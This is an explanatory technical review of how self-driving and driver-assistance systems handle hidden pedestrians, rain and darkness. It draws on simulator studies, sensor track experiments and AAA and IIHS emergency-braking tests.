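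Newer driving models use one network to turn camera images into a planned path, with no separate step that accounts for pedestrians who might be hidden. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether such a model can learn to be cautious about hidden pedestrians. They rebuilt real street scenes in a simulator and added a parked vehicle, with a pedestrian who came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before the car would reach them. After five rounds of training, a model with one front camera produced collision-free plans in 76.5% of the test scenes, up from 39%. Most of the gain came from slowing before the parked vehicle. The model's score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 4.5% to 18.5%.

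Luo and colleagues then tested the model in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one run out of five, and the trained model in four. The trained model was driving at about 10 km/h when the dummy appeared, compared with 14 for the original, and had 3.6 seconds left instead of 1.9. With only five runs each, chance alone would produce an improvement this large in safe passages about one time in ten. A version with further training passed safely in 86% of simulator runs, compared with 43%, but in only two of five track runs. The track runs, though few, should therefore count for more than the simulator scores.

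### Whether such planners are too timid

The usual objection is that a car allowing for every hidden person would hardly move. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, calculated that if pedestrians could emerge at the fastest speed humanly possible, a car would have to drive at under 1 metre per second even 5 metres from parked cars. It called this "too defensive".

Graubohm and colleagues found that milder assumptions also slow a car considerably. They simulated a car passing three motorhomes in a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and only 0.325 metres to spare. The trip took 16.8 seconds when the car made no allowance for hidden people. It took 29.1 seconds when the car allowed for pedestrians at walking speed, with a reaction time of 1 second and ordinary braking, and the car slowed to less than walking pace at each motorhome. Assuming sprinting pedestrians and an icy road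 raised the time to 76 seconds. They also noted that under Mobileye's safety model, a car is free of blame only if its average speed, from the moment the pedestrian appears until the collision, is lower than the pedestrian's. To meet that condition, a car might have to pass parked vehicles at under 10 km/h.

One partial remedy for a blocked view is to slow down earlier and more gently. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 54 km/h approaching a crest, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. With an ordinary planner, the car keeps its speed and cannot stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. With an added safety check, it brakes hard at the last moment, whether or not anything is there, and then accelerates again. Their planner anticipates the shorter view and slows the car in advance, so that it can always stop safely. This is more comfortable, but the car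 still has to slow down, because with the braking limit they used, it can stop within 15 metres only from about 41 km/h or less.

Another approach is to weigh hidden road users by how likely they are to be there and how much they matter. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) trains models to identify the hidden road users that could affect the car's plan. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, use a risk map learned from traffic data. In 100 recorded scenes, the shortest time to collision averaged 7.7 seconds with their planner, 4.4 with a worst-case planner and 3.6 with no allowance for hidden traffic. A car can increase its time to collision simply by driving slower, and none of their four measures records travel time, so the result does not show that their planner is less cautious.

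Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both in *OnCue*. They added hidden road users to recorded traffic and checked whether any of 1,316 possible manoeuvres would have avoided a collision. The table shows their results for 61 pedestrian cases in which no manoeuvre would have worked once the pedestrian appeared, but at least one would have worked with an earlier view.

| Planner | Collisions | Collisions if obstacles were transparent | Distance in 4 s with no pedestrian |
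|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Same rule, driving slower | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Same rule with imaginary hidden road users | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed, which compares several candidate plans | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The 100% in the top row follows from how the cases were chosen. More surprisingly, simply driving slower led to fewer collisions and more distance covered than using the occlusion-aware planner. With hidden vehicles, the occlusion-aware planner covered more distance (49.3 metres compared with 36.7) but collided slightly more often. Planning for people who may be hidden is a sound idea, but a crude version can perform worse than a lower speed limit.

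Some of these collisions are avoidable. When Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on examples of successful avoidance, its collisions fell from 78% to 24% in cases where a late manoeuvre could still work. It also drove a shorter distance when nothing was there, 58 metres in 8 seconds instead of 71. But collisions still fell from 77% to 42% in the cases where the retrained version drove at least as far as the original, so slower driving doesn't explain all of the improvement.

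Training can also make a model too cautious. Luo and colleagues included training scenes with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian. When they left these scenes out, the share of collision-free plans rose from 75% to 94%, but the model learned to brake for parked vehicles in general, and its progress score on the empty road fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

The objection is strongest on streets lined with parked cars. Passing one van at 23 km/h instead of 50 adds a couple of seconds, plus the time to slow down and speed up again. Driving a 500-metre street at 23 km/h takes 79 seconds instead of 36. Graubohm and colleagues argue that the public should help decide how much risk to accept to save that time, since developers will otherwise decide it for whole fleets.

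### Feet, shadows and headlamp light

A camera can sometimes find signs of a person or vehicle that it cannot see directly.

Feet may show under a parked van, but only from certain distances. Suppose the van is 5.5 metres long with 25 cm of clearance, and a child stands just in front of it. From 30 metres behind the van, the example camera can see the bottom 6 cm of the child's shoes, which is about 3 pixels. At 20 metres the camera is looking down too steeply, and the van's rear bumper hides the shoes. A camera in the car's bumper, half a metre above the road, would see 11 cm even from 10 metres, or about 15 pixels, if the van's wheels were not in the way and there was enough light underneath.

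A shadow can also reveal a hidden person. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 1.2-metre child casts a shadow 2.1 metres long, which may reach the road before the child does. But if the sun is on the child's side of the street, the van casts an even longer shadow, and the child's may disappear into it.

At night, an approaching car lights up guardrails, hedges and the road surface before its headlamps come into view. Drivers use this glow without thinking about it, but most detectors look for the headlamps themselves. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) explains that the glow is harder to detect because a headlamp is a small, intense spot with sharp edges, while its reflection can be a large patch that fades gradually. To train detectors to find the glow, Saralajew, Ohnemus and colleagues labelled headlamps and their reflections in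 59,746 images from 346 scenes on rural roads (*A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night*, 2021).

Rain makes headlamp glow harder to find because streaks and drops also produce bright patches. In *ProvRain*, Varathakumaran and Paramanandham (2025) trained a network to remove rain from the images first. The rate of successful early warnings rose from 65.9% to 88.7%, while processing speed fell from 20 to 14 frames per second. The method could help detect vehicles at a blind bend or crest, but not children or cats, because they have no headlamps.

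### Radar around corners

Radar waves bounce off car doors, walls and the road, so an echo can reach the car from a pedestrian who is out of sight. The radar places the pedestrian in the wrong spot, as a mirror would, so the software has to work out where the wave bounced. Research on moving vehicles and people behind corners goes back at least to *Seeing Around Street Corners* (2019) and continues in *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar* (2026).

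Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, combined a camera with a radar on the front corner of a car. The camera finds the parked vehicles and roughly estimates their distance, and the radar corrects the estimate. The software then traces each moving echo back along its path, reflecting it off the sides of the parked vehicles, to find the pedestrian's true position.

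In the simplest test, the system detected a pedestrian between two parked vehicles 1.4 seconds before any part of them appeared in the camera image. The shortest lead time was half a second, for a pedestrian walking quickly. The estimated positions were off by 0.3 to 0.6 metres on average. A second pedestrian in plain view made the results worse by creating false echoes and blocking some of the real ones.

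A warning that comes w seconds before the child appears adds w to y/u in the formula, so half a second of warning raises the safe speed in the example from 23 km/h to 48. But Kim and colleagues recorded their data with the car only 7 metres from the centre of the crossing. The example car can stop within that distance from about 29 km/h. From further back, the gap between the parked vehicles looks narrower and lets fewer waves through. Of the other methods Kim and colleagues describe, one uses reflections from the ground but assumes a single parked vehicle, and another needs the pedestrian's head to be visible. A camera-only car has no equivalent of any of these methods.

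### Warnings from other vehicles and roadside cameras

An oncoming car or a camera on a lamp post may have a clear view of the child behind the van. Either could send the child's position by radio to warn the approaching car, which would not need a new sensor.

Ma and colleagues' results for transparent obstacles give an idea of the most this could achieve. The simple planner's collision rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, but LatentDriver's did not fall at all. Ma and colleagues think this is because LatentDriver only takes in objects within a fixed area around the car, which can leave out a road user who is already visible.

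Pedestrians' phones could also send warnings. *Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) calculates how early the alert must come. If a car is travelling at 60 km/h, the driver reacts in half a second and brakes gently at 5 metres per second squared, and the pedestrian walks at 1.6 metres per second, the phone must send the alert while the pedestrian is at least 6.1 metres from the crossing. The paper uses 10 metres to be safe. Many people within 10 metres of a crossing don't intend to use it, so a wide margin leads to false alarms.

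The main weakness of roadside systems is coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that these systems help only where they have been installed and are expensive to maintain. A car cannot treat the absence of a warning as proof that the space behind a van is empty, so it would still have to slow down on most streets. Fixed equipment makes more sense at known danger spots, such as a school entrance or a stretch of road where deer often cross. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) describes one such system, which detects deer with thermal cameras and sends warnings to vehicles.

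### What gets through leaves

A hedge has gaps, so it usually hides a person less completely than a van does. Suppose 30% of the straight lines through a hedge are open. In daylight, the camera sees about 30% of the person behind it, in scattered pieces. At night, the headlamps also light only about 30% of the person, and they do so through different gaps because they are in a different place from the camera. Only about 9% of the person is then both lit and in view. If the hedge were twice as thick, that would fall to less than 1%.

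A thermal camera has an advantage here because the person's heat passes through the hedge only once, so the camera would still see 30% through the thinner hedge. Lidar light goes out and back along almost the same line, so lidar would also see 30%, although few of its widely spaced points may land on the person. Neither sensor can usefully see through the leaves themselves.

There is little evidence from cars on real roads, and most of the measurements come from drones. The deer-warning study lists the ability to detect heat "through moderate vegetation" among the strengths of thermal cameras, but only as a general remark in its review of earlier work. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) reports less encouraging results from a search for rabbits among dense shrubs in South Africa, where a person on the ground can see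 only a metre or two through the bush. The vegetation made the temperature difference between the rabbits and their surroundings much smaller than expected, and the drone's viewing angle determined how much of the ground it could see. A car has to look through the shrubs from the side, which is the worst angle.

Combining many views can make it much easier to find people hidden by foliage. In *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020), a drone took thermal images from many points above a forest, and software merged them so that the trees blurred away. This method found 93% of the people on the ground, and 96% of its detections were correct. Single thermal images were not generally good enough. A car driving past a hedge also collects views from many points, but for only a second or two, and the person or animal may be moving. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy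 Occlusion* (2026) combines visible and thermal images, but its proof of concept used a smartphone and a simulated forest.

The nearest evidence for radar comes from farming. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) notes that radar penetrates dust that interferes with cameras and lidar. Leaves are harder to penetrate because the waves of a 77 GHz car radar are about 4 mm long, much longer than a grain of dust but shorter than most leaves, and the water in leaves absorbs and scatters them. Some of the signal will get through a thin hedge, but the farming results don't show how much.

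## Track experiments on sensors in artificial rain and darkness

The optical calculations suggest that rain in the air reduces a camera's contrast only modestly, and that darkness and water on the glass do more harm. Several groups have measured these losses by fixing a camera, radar or lidar to a car or a stand, putting a dummy or another car under rows of sprinklers, and recording what each sensor detects and at what distance. The sensors don't control the brakes in these tests, so a poor result comes from the sensor or its detection software, not from a cautious braking rule.

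### Range lost in rain

The Virginia Smart Roads test track has sprinklers along 200 metres of road. In *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, Cowan and Stowe (2024) used the track to re-create the approach to an emergency stop, with a car and a pedestrian dummy as targets. At average rainfall rates of 21 and 40 mm/h, they measured detection range, the greatest distance at which a sensor reliably detects a target.

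The table gives the losses at 40 mm/h and their effect on an imaginary sensor with a range of 100 metres in dry weather. The last column is the highest speed from which a car could stop within the remaining range on a wet road, with a 1-second reaction time and braking at 5 metres per second squared. At the full 100 metres, that speed would be 97 km/h.

| Sensor and target | Range lost at 40 mm/h | Range left from 100 m | Highest speed |
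|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range and short-range cameras | at least 60% | 40 m or less | 56 km/h or less |
| Camera with driver-assistance software, car target only | 20% | 80 m | 85 km/h |
| Lidar | about 40% | 60 m | 72 km/h |
| Radar, car target | about 20% | 80 m | 85 km/h |
| Radar, pedestrian target | more than for the car | under 80 m | under 85 km/h |

Water on the glass, which Cowan and Stowe name as one cause of sensor losses in rain, probably accounts for much of the cameras' 60% loss. Haze in the air cannot explain a loss that large. According to the extinction formulas, rain of 40 mm/h removes only 9 to 14% of the contrast over 40 metres. A target at 40 metres also looks two and a half times as tall as it does at 100, so a camera that can detect it at 100 metres in dry air should detect it at 40 metres through that much haze.

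Software seems to matter as well. The camera that lost only 20% of its range came with its own detection software for driver assistance, and Cowan and Stowe think this may be why it did better. But the camera itself was also different, so the comparison can't confirm that the software was responsible. That camera also detected only the car, so the test doesn't show how much range a production camera loses when detecting pedestrians.

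The radar result for cars roughly matches theory. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard formula for the loss at 77 GHz, 1.13R^0.72 decibels per kilometre, where R is the rainfall rate in mm/h. At 40 mm/h, the loss is 16 decibels per kilometre, so a signal travelling 100 metres out and 100 metres back loses about half its strength. A radar echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, so rain this heavy shortens the radar's range fairly little, by about 15% for a target detectable at 100 metres in dry air and 20% for one detectable at 150 metres.

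The same formula does not fit the result for the pedestrian. People reflect less than cars, so the radar's dry range for them is shorter and the signal has less rain to cross. With a dry range of 60 metres, the predicted loss is only about 10%, but Cowan and Stowe measured a larger loss for the pedestrian than for the car, which they attributed to the weaker echo. Echoes from the raindrops may explain why a weak echo matters so much. In dry air, range grows with the fourth root of how strongly a target reflects. Where rain echoes set the limit, a formula from Li and colleagues implies that range grows with the square root. A target that reflects a tenth as much as a car would then have 32% of the car's range, compared with 56% in dry air.

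### Measuring a reliable distance

A detector may report a pedestrian at 70 metres in one frame and miss him in the next, so researchers need a rule for defining its detection range. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Perception Characteristics Distance* and apply it to SensorRainFall, a set of 1,231 images from the same Virginia track. The images show a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy at distances of 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight, rainy daylight, a rainy night, and a rainy night under street lights.

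For each image, they take the detector's most confident "person" box, however low its confidence. They compare this box with the true one by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 0 for boxes that don't touch and 1 for a perfect match. The score for the image is

y = IoU × confidence

A smooth curve through the scores gives their average at each distance. Next, a statistical test finds the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes abruptly, and Jiang and colleagues calculate a separate standard deviation for each stretch between them. They assume that the scores at any distance follow a bell curve with that average and standard deviation. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is then

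PCD = the largest distance at which P(y > y₀) > p₀

where y₀ is the lowest acceptable score and p₀ is the required probability of reaching it.

Suppose the scores at 40 metres average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, y₀ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.8. The chance of an acceptable score is 84%, so the detector passes at 40 metres. With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance would be 69% and the detector would fail. This sensitivity to scatter is the metric's main advantage over measures that ignore it. The advantage disappears if p₀ is 0.5, because half of a bell curve lies above its average, however wide the curve is.

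The definition takes the largest distance at which a detector passes, so one that fails at 40 metres but passes again at 50 scores 50 metres. Every image also contains a pedestrian and only the best box counts, so a detector that reported people all over the road would hardly be penalised.

### Ten detectors and a dummy in a poncho

Jiang and colleagues tested ten ready-made neural networks. Five draw boxes around objects, and five are segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. The table, from the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance*, gives each network's PCD for the pedestrian dummy, averaged over many values of y₀ and p₀. These averages are useful for comparing conditions, but they are not the distances at which a network first finds the dummy. The strictest thresholds, which few detections meet, lower the averages.

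| Network | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Box detectors* | | | | |
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 m | 18.7 m | 4.6 m | 4.1 m |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 m | 12.6 m | 14.1 m | 10.2 m |
| DyHead | 22.4 m | 20.8 m | 10.1 m | 5.5 m |
| YOLOX | 13.5 m | 8.0 m | 6.0 m | 3.0 m |
| GLIP | 27.4 m | 34.5 m | 24.2 m | 13.6 m |
| *Segmentation models* | | | | |
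| Mask R-CNN | 21.1 m | 2.2 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 23.4 m | 24.4 m | 0 m | 2.9 m |
| SOLOv2 | 9.3 m | 3.5 m | 0 m | 1.4 m |
| Mask2Former | 23.5 m | 15.9 m | 0 m | 5.0 m |
| RTMDet | 5.9 m | 3.2 m | 0 m | 3.4 m |

Daytime rain lowered the score by 15% on average across the five box detectors, and going from a rainy day to a rainy night lowered it by a further 38%. For the car, the two losses were 24% and 62%. Darkness therefore lowered the score more than rain did, at least when it was already raining.

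The choice of network mattered as much as the weather. On the rainy night, GLIP still scored higher than three of the other box detectors did on a clear day. GLIP and ConvNeXt-V2 improved in daytime rain, GLIP by 26%. Rain is unlikely to make a person easier to see, so something else about the images probably changed, such as the sunlight or the background. The pedestrian was also farther away in the rainy-day images, at an average of 153 metres compared with 108 on the clear day, and there were fewer of these images, so the short-range scores are based on less data.

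With the street lights on, all five box detectors did worse on the pedestrian dummy, but four of the five did better on the car. The plastic poncho that kept the dummy dry may be one reason. In pilot tests, it created a "halo" that made the dummy easier to see. Shiny plastic in the headlamps may stand out less against a lit background than against a black one.

The segmentation models' zero scores for the dummy on the rainy night are suspect. The dummy came as close as 4.6 metres, and all five models scored zero even when it was large in the image. The box detectors found it at that size, with an average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that counts both correct and false detections) of 0.29 to 0.88. The segmentation models also found the car on the same night, at average distances of 12 to 25 metres. If they had drawn the dummy's outline badly, it would still have overlapped somewhat with the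 true outline, but the mean score was 0.002 or less. All five models may have missed the dummy every time, but a fault in the hand-drawn outlines for that condition would produce the same zeros. Until someone checks those outlines, the box detectors' results are safer to rely on.

Other weaknesses affect the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues used networks trained on general collections of photographs and did not train them further on driving or rain, so a carmaker's own network might do much better. The poncho was more visible than most pedestrians' clothes and probably helped the detectors, although the dummy wore it in dry weather too. The dataset has no images from a clear night, so nobody can tell how much of the night-time loss would have occurred without rain.

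Even the amount of rain is uncertain. The main text gives 64 mm/h, citing Cowan and Stowe, but their abstract gives averages of 21 and 40 mm/h, and the supplement gives nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h. Light would attenuate roughly 40 to 50% faster in rain of 64 mm/h than in rain of 40 mm/h. A designer can use the results to rank conditions and networks, but not to work out how much range is lost at a given rainfall rate.

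### Darkness without rain

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (2026), Perez, Aparicio and colleagues from the Spanish test centre IDIADA and the safety-rating body Euro NCAP tested sensors in darkness without rain. They fitted a saloon with a production-grade camera behind the windscreen and a long-range radar in the grille. They drove it at car targets under standard conditions, then under the variations in Euro NCAP's 2026 rules. These include darkness of about 1 lux, a few times the light of a full moon. The team measured the true distance to the targets using satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres.

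Darkness reduced the camera's performance more than any other variation did. The camera detected the target less often and misjudged its distance and speed more, which Perez and colleagues call a "very significant performance degradation". The radar's performance hardly changed. The scoring was lenient about position, since a detection counted if it was within 5 metres of the target or within 15% of the true distance. At 100 metres, a detection could be 15 metres out and still count.

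The study used one camera and one radar, so it cannot show how much performance other models would lose. It included no pedestrians, animals or rain. Pedestrians would probably be harder for the camera to detect than cars, because cars are larger and have reflectors and lamps.

Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning their control software, without paying for more accurate sensors. That is plausible for a car with both a camera and a radar. In a camera-only car, better brake tuning would not help the camera detect what it misses in the dark.

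Some of the failures came from the sensors' narrow fields of view, not from the light. When the target car crossed from the side, usually neither sensor detected it early enough to be useful. The camera covered only 52 degrees, and the radar's long-range beam only 18. This limit also matters for detecting people who step out from behind a van, because they too come into view from the side.

In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) tested a camera, a radar and a lidar by day and in complete darkness in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A white SUV drove towards the sensors from 20 metres away, in dry air and in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h. By day, the camera's detector gave similar confidence scores in dry air and rain, which suggests that even a downpour has little effect on detection at such short range. In the dark, the scores were far lower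 and the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes.

The SUV had its own lights on, but no other lamps shone towards it. A real car's headlamps would help its camera, so the test is harsher than most roads in this respect. However, a pedestrian would probably be harder to detect than the SUV because pedestrians have no lights of their own.

The radar detected the SUV in every condition, but it also picked up raindrops, out to about 5 metres in the lighter rain and 11 metres in the heavier rain. Rain affected the lidar more, cutting the number of points it recorded on the ground from about 14,000 to 8,000, partly because puddles deflected the laser beams.

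### A pedestrian dummy indoors

*Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of pedestrian detection in much heavier rain, also in the Ingolstadt hall. The researchers photographed a dummy at 5-metre intervals from 5 to 50 metres, in rain of 20 to 100 mm/h. They ran two general-purpose detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. Both detectors' confidence scores began to fall noticeably beyond 30 metres. The table shows some of the hardest cases.

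| Rain and distance | YOLO11x confidence | DETR confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 80 mm/h, 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 80 mm/h, 50 m | not detected | 0.83 |
| 100 mm/h, 40 m | not detected | 0.87 |

At 40 metres in 80 mm/h of rain, YOLO11x only just cleared the threshold. Both networks processed the same images, so the difference comes from the software. Fadl and colleagues suggest that DETR does better because it relates every part of the image to every other part. That may be true, but in the Virginia images a related network, Deformable DETR, lost more of its score on the rainy night than any other box detector, so the evidence is too mixed to conclude that one design suits rain best.

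A high confidence score also doesn't prove that a detector is better, because some networks give high scores more readily than others and the test did not count false alarms. Each result comes from 20 nearly identical frames of one motionless dummy. Fadl and colleagues also recorded the dummy in dry air by headlamp light and in darkness, but their published scores don't include those images.

Weihmayr and colleagues tested a radar and a lidar on a similar dummy in the same hall, at distances from 3 to 44 metres in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h. They counted the dummy as detected if the radar returned at least one steady point from it or the lidar at least ten. The signal losses agreed fairly well with standard formulas for rain. The lidar formula needed only a small correction (6% in one table and 16% in another). The radar formula needed no correction for rain once they had corrected an offset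 also present in dry air.

This seems to conflict with the large radar loss for pedestrians in Virginia, but the hall was too short to show a loss at long range. In some conditions, the radar still detected the dummy at the far end. In the heaviest rain, the radar returned more points than expected from around the dummy at up to 15 metres. Some of these were probably echoes from raindrops, which might explain the Virginia result.

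### Errors in position

Some earlier tests measured how accurately sensors locate objects. Li and colleagues, from Graz University of Technology, used an outdoor track in Austria with 100 metres of sprinklers. They fitted a car with a Mobileye camera, a Continental radar and a 16-beam lidar, and carried out seven traffic manoeuvres with other vehicles in rain of 25 and 100 mm/h. The wipers were on, and the track had good artificial lighting at night. The table shows the average error in the measured sideways position of the other vehicles.

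| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2 cm | 45 cm | 2 cm |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 1 cm | 47 cm | 5 cm |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 3 cm | 51 cm | 7 cm |
| Night, dry | 6 cm | 46 cm | 4 cm |
| Night, 25 mm/h | 9 cm | 55 cm | 6 cm |

The spread of the camera's errors was about 30% wider in moderate rain than in dry weather, and 55% wider in heavy rain. Its average error was smaller in moderate rain than in dry weather, but this doesn't mean the camera was more accurate, because errors to the left and right can cancel out in an average.

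The radar is nearly immune to weather, but its half-metre error means it is not good enough alone. An error that size can make a pedestrian waiting at the kerb appear to be in the car's path, or the reverse.

These results suggest that a production camera behind a working wiper can locate the cars it detects to within centimetres, even in a downpour. They provide little evidence about missed road users, because a vehicle that the camera fails to detect has no measured position and so adds no error. The tests also had no pedestrians, no unlit road and no heavy rain at night.

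### How well sprinklers imitate rain

All of these results depend on rain from nozzles. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, compared such rain with about 10,000 measurements of natural rain. The nozzle rain had too many small, slow drops and fell unevenly. At a single setting, the average intensity along different paths within a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h.

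Drop size matters because small drops block more light for the same amount of water. If all the drops are the same size, the extinction coefficient is roughly

σ = 3R / (Dv)

where R is the depth of rain falling per second, D is the diameter of the drops and v is their speed. At 40 mm/h, drops 2 mm wide falling at 6.5 metres per second would remove about 10% of the contrast over 40 metres. Drops 1 mm wide falling at 4 metres per second would remove about 28%. Artificial rain can therefore be hazier than real rain of the same rate. Even 28% is not enough to explain why the Virginia cameras lost 60% of their range.

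The nozzles may also deliver less water than the operator sets. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at an outdoor rain field in Ingolstadt, where a setting of 50 mm/h produced 31 mm/h, and at a French facility, where a setting of 101 mm/h produced 83 mm/h. They also describe a lidar test in which the number of points from the target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm/h. To reach that rate, the testers had changed the nozzles, which also changed the size and spread of the drops. A loss reported at 100 mm/h in one hall may therefore not match a loss reported at the same rate in another. The Virginia study is stronger on this point because its rates are averages for the rain during the tests.

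Real roads add other problems. The Ingolstadt hall has no wind, and none of these tests included the spray behind a lorry. Stowe and colleagues found that road grime also significantly shortens a sensor's range.

### No test with a cat or a dog

No published track experiment appears to have measured how far away a car's camera, radar or lidar can detect an animal the size of a cat, dog or fox, in any weather. The closest is *Measurements of Deer with RADAR and LIDAR for Active Safety Systems* (2015), which measured radar and lidar reflections from deer but did not test a camera.

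Test dummies also tend to represent large animals. 4activeSystems' *4activeAN* (2024) lists dummies of roe deer, white-tailed deer, moose, wild boar and cows, with optional heating for tests of thermal cameras. The roe deer is about a metre long and a metre tall. At 60 metres, it would be around 35 pixels high in the example camera from the optics calculations, compared with 9 for a cat. Detecting the deer dummy would therefore be weak evidence that a system can detect a cat.

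The Virginia images offer an indirect clue about small animals, because the supplement reports scores separately by the pedestrian dummy's size in the image. By the usual convention, an object counts as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. On the rainy night, the box detectors' average precision was between 0 and 0.07 when the dummy was small in the image, and between 0.49 and 0.93 at the next size up. Even in clear daylight, it reached only 0.22 for the small size. With the example camera, an adult becomes small at about 60 metres and a cat at about 21 metres, which is less than the stopping distance from 50 km/h even on a dry road. This is only a rough guide, because a cat's different shape may make it easier or harder to recognise than a person at the same size. Testing a heated, cat-sized dummy on the same track would give a much better answer.

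## Track tests of complete cars at night, in rain and with hidden pedestrians

A car can detect a pedestrian in time and still hit him if its software waits too long to brake. Tests of complete cars measure whether the car stops and, if it doesn't, its speed at impact. They don't show whether the sensors, the software or the brakes were at fault in a collision. Two American organisations, the motoring club AAA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, have published detailed results.

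### Four cars and a crossing pedestrian

When AAA tested pedestrian AEB at night in 2019, all four cars hit an adult dummy in every run, without any warning or braking. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeats the test with newer versions of the same models: a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. The newer cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs.

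Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) on a dry track. In the night runs, it used dipped headlamps and there was no street lighting. A robotic platform carried the dummy across the car's path at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the bumper would hit it if the car did not slow down. When the car gave a collision warning, the driver released the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer. AAA did five runs by day and five at night with the dummy in ordinary clothes. It then repeated them with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those roadworkers wear.

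The table shows how many runs out of five ended without a collision. The last two columns give the average distance at which each car warned of the dummy in ordinary clothes.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility | Warning distance, day | Warning distance, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 18 m | 9 m (3 runs) |
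| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 22 m | 22 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 19 m | 11 m (4 runs) |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 25 m | 26 m |

Darkness barely changed how early the Tesla and the Camry gave their warnings. The Accord and the Malibu warned at little more than half their daytime distance, and gave no warning in a combined three runs.

The Tesla did slightly worse by day than at night, and its cameras were probably not the reason. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it warned the driver in all five runs but never applied the automatic brakes. Two runs ended in collisions at about 26 km/h. AAA credits regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, with preventing collisions in the other three. This braking peaked at 0.2 g, at which a car doing 40 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop. In those three runs, the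 car was only 25 to 27 metres from the dummy when it warned the driver, so it must still have been moving when it reached the crossing point and would have hit a person who had stopped in the middle of the lane. It probably missed the dummy because the dummy had just walked clear, by 14 to 22 centimetres.

At night, the Tesla's automatic brakes came on in every run, but only 2.4 to 4 metres before the dummy. By then the car had slowed to about 30 km/h and needed about 3.5 metres to stop. It missed the dummy by 26 to 46 centimetres in four runs and hit it at 14 km/h in the fifth. If the car had still been doing 40 km/h when the brakes came on, with the same 0.38 seconds left before impact, it would have hit the dummy at about 22 km/h. The software might brake earlier for a driver who ignores the warning, but AAA did not test that. The Camry began braking about 13 metres from the dummy and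 never came closer than 1.4 metres.

These results show that a camera-only car can detect an adult in the dark early enough to stop from 40 km/h, but not how it would do at higher speeds. In the example camera from the optics calculations, a dummy 1.8 metres tall would be almost 150 pixels high at 25 metres, so this is an easy distance for a camera. A car doing 100 km/h would need to detect the dummy at about three times that distance.

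Five runs are also too few to rank the better cars. A car that avoids the dummy only half the time would score four or five out of five in nearly 20% of such tests.

### Reflective clothing and street lighting

The Accord gave no warning in any of the five night runs with high-visibility clothing, and hit the dummy at full speed each time. With ordinary clothes, it had at least responded in three runs. If the clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance about one time in twelve, so AAA's runs alone are not conclusive. But another Honda had behaved similarly in an IIHS study earlier that year.

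In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. They varied the street lighting (none, 10 lux or 20 lux) and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips at the joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person by the way the limbs move.

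The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2% (one collision). Of all 167 trials, 59% ended in a collision. The next table shows how much speed each car lost on average before it reached the dummy. A figure of 100% means the car stopped in time.
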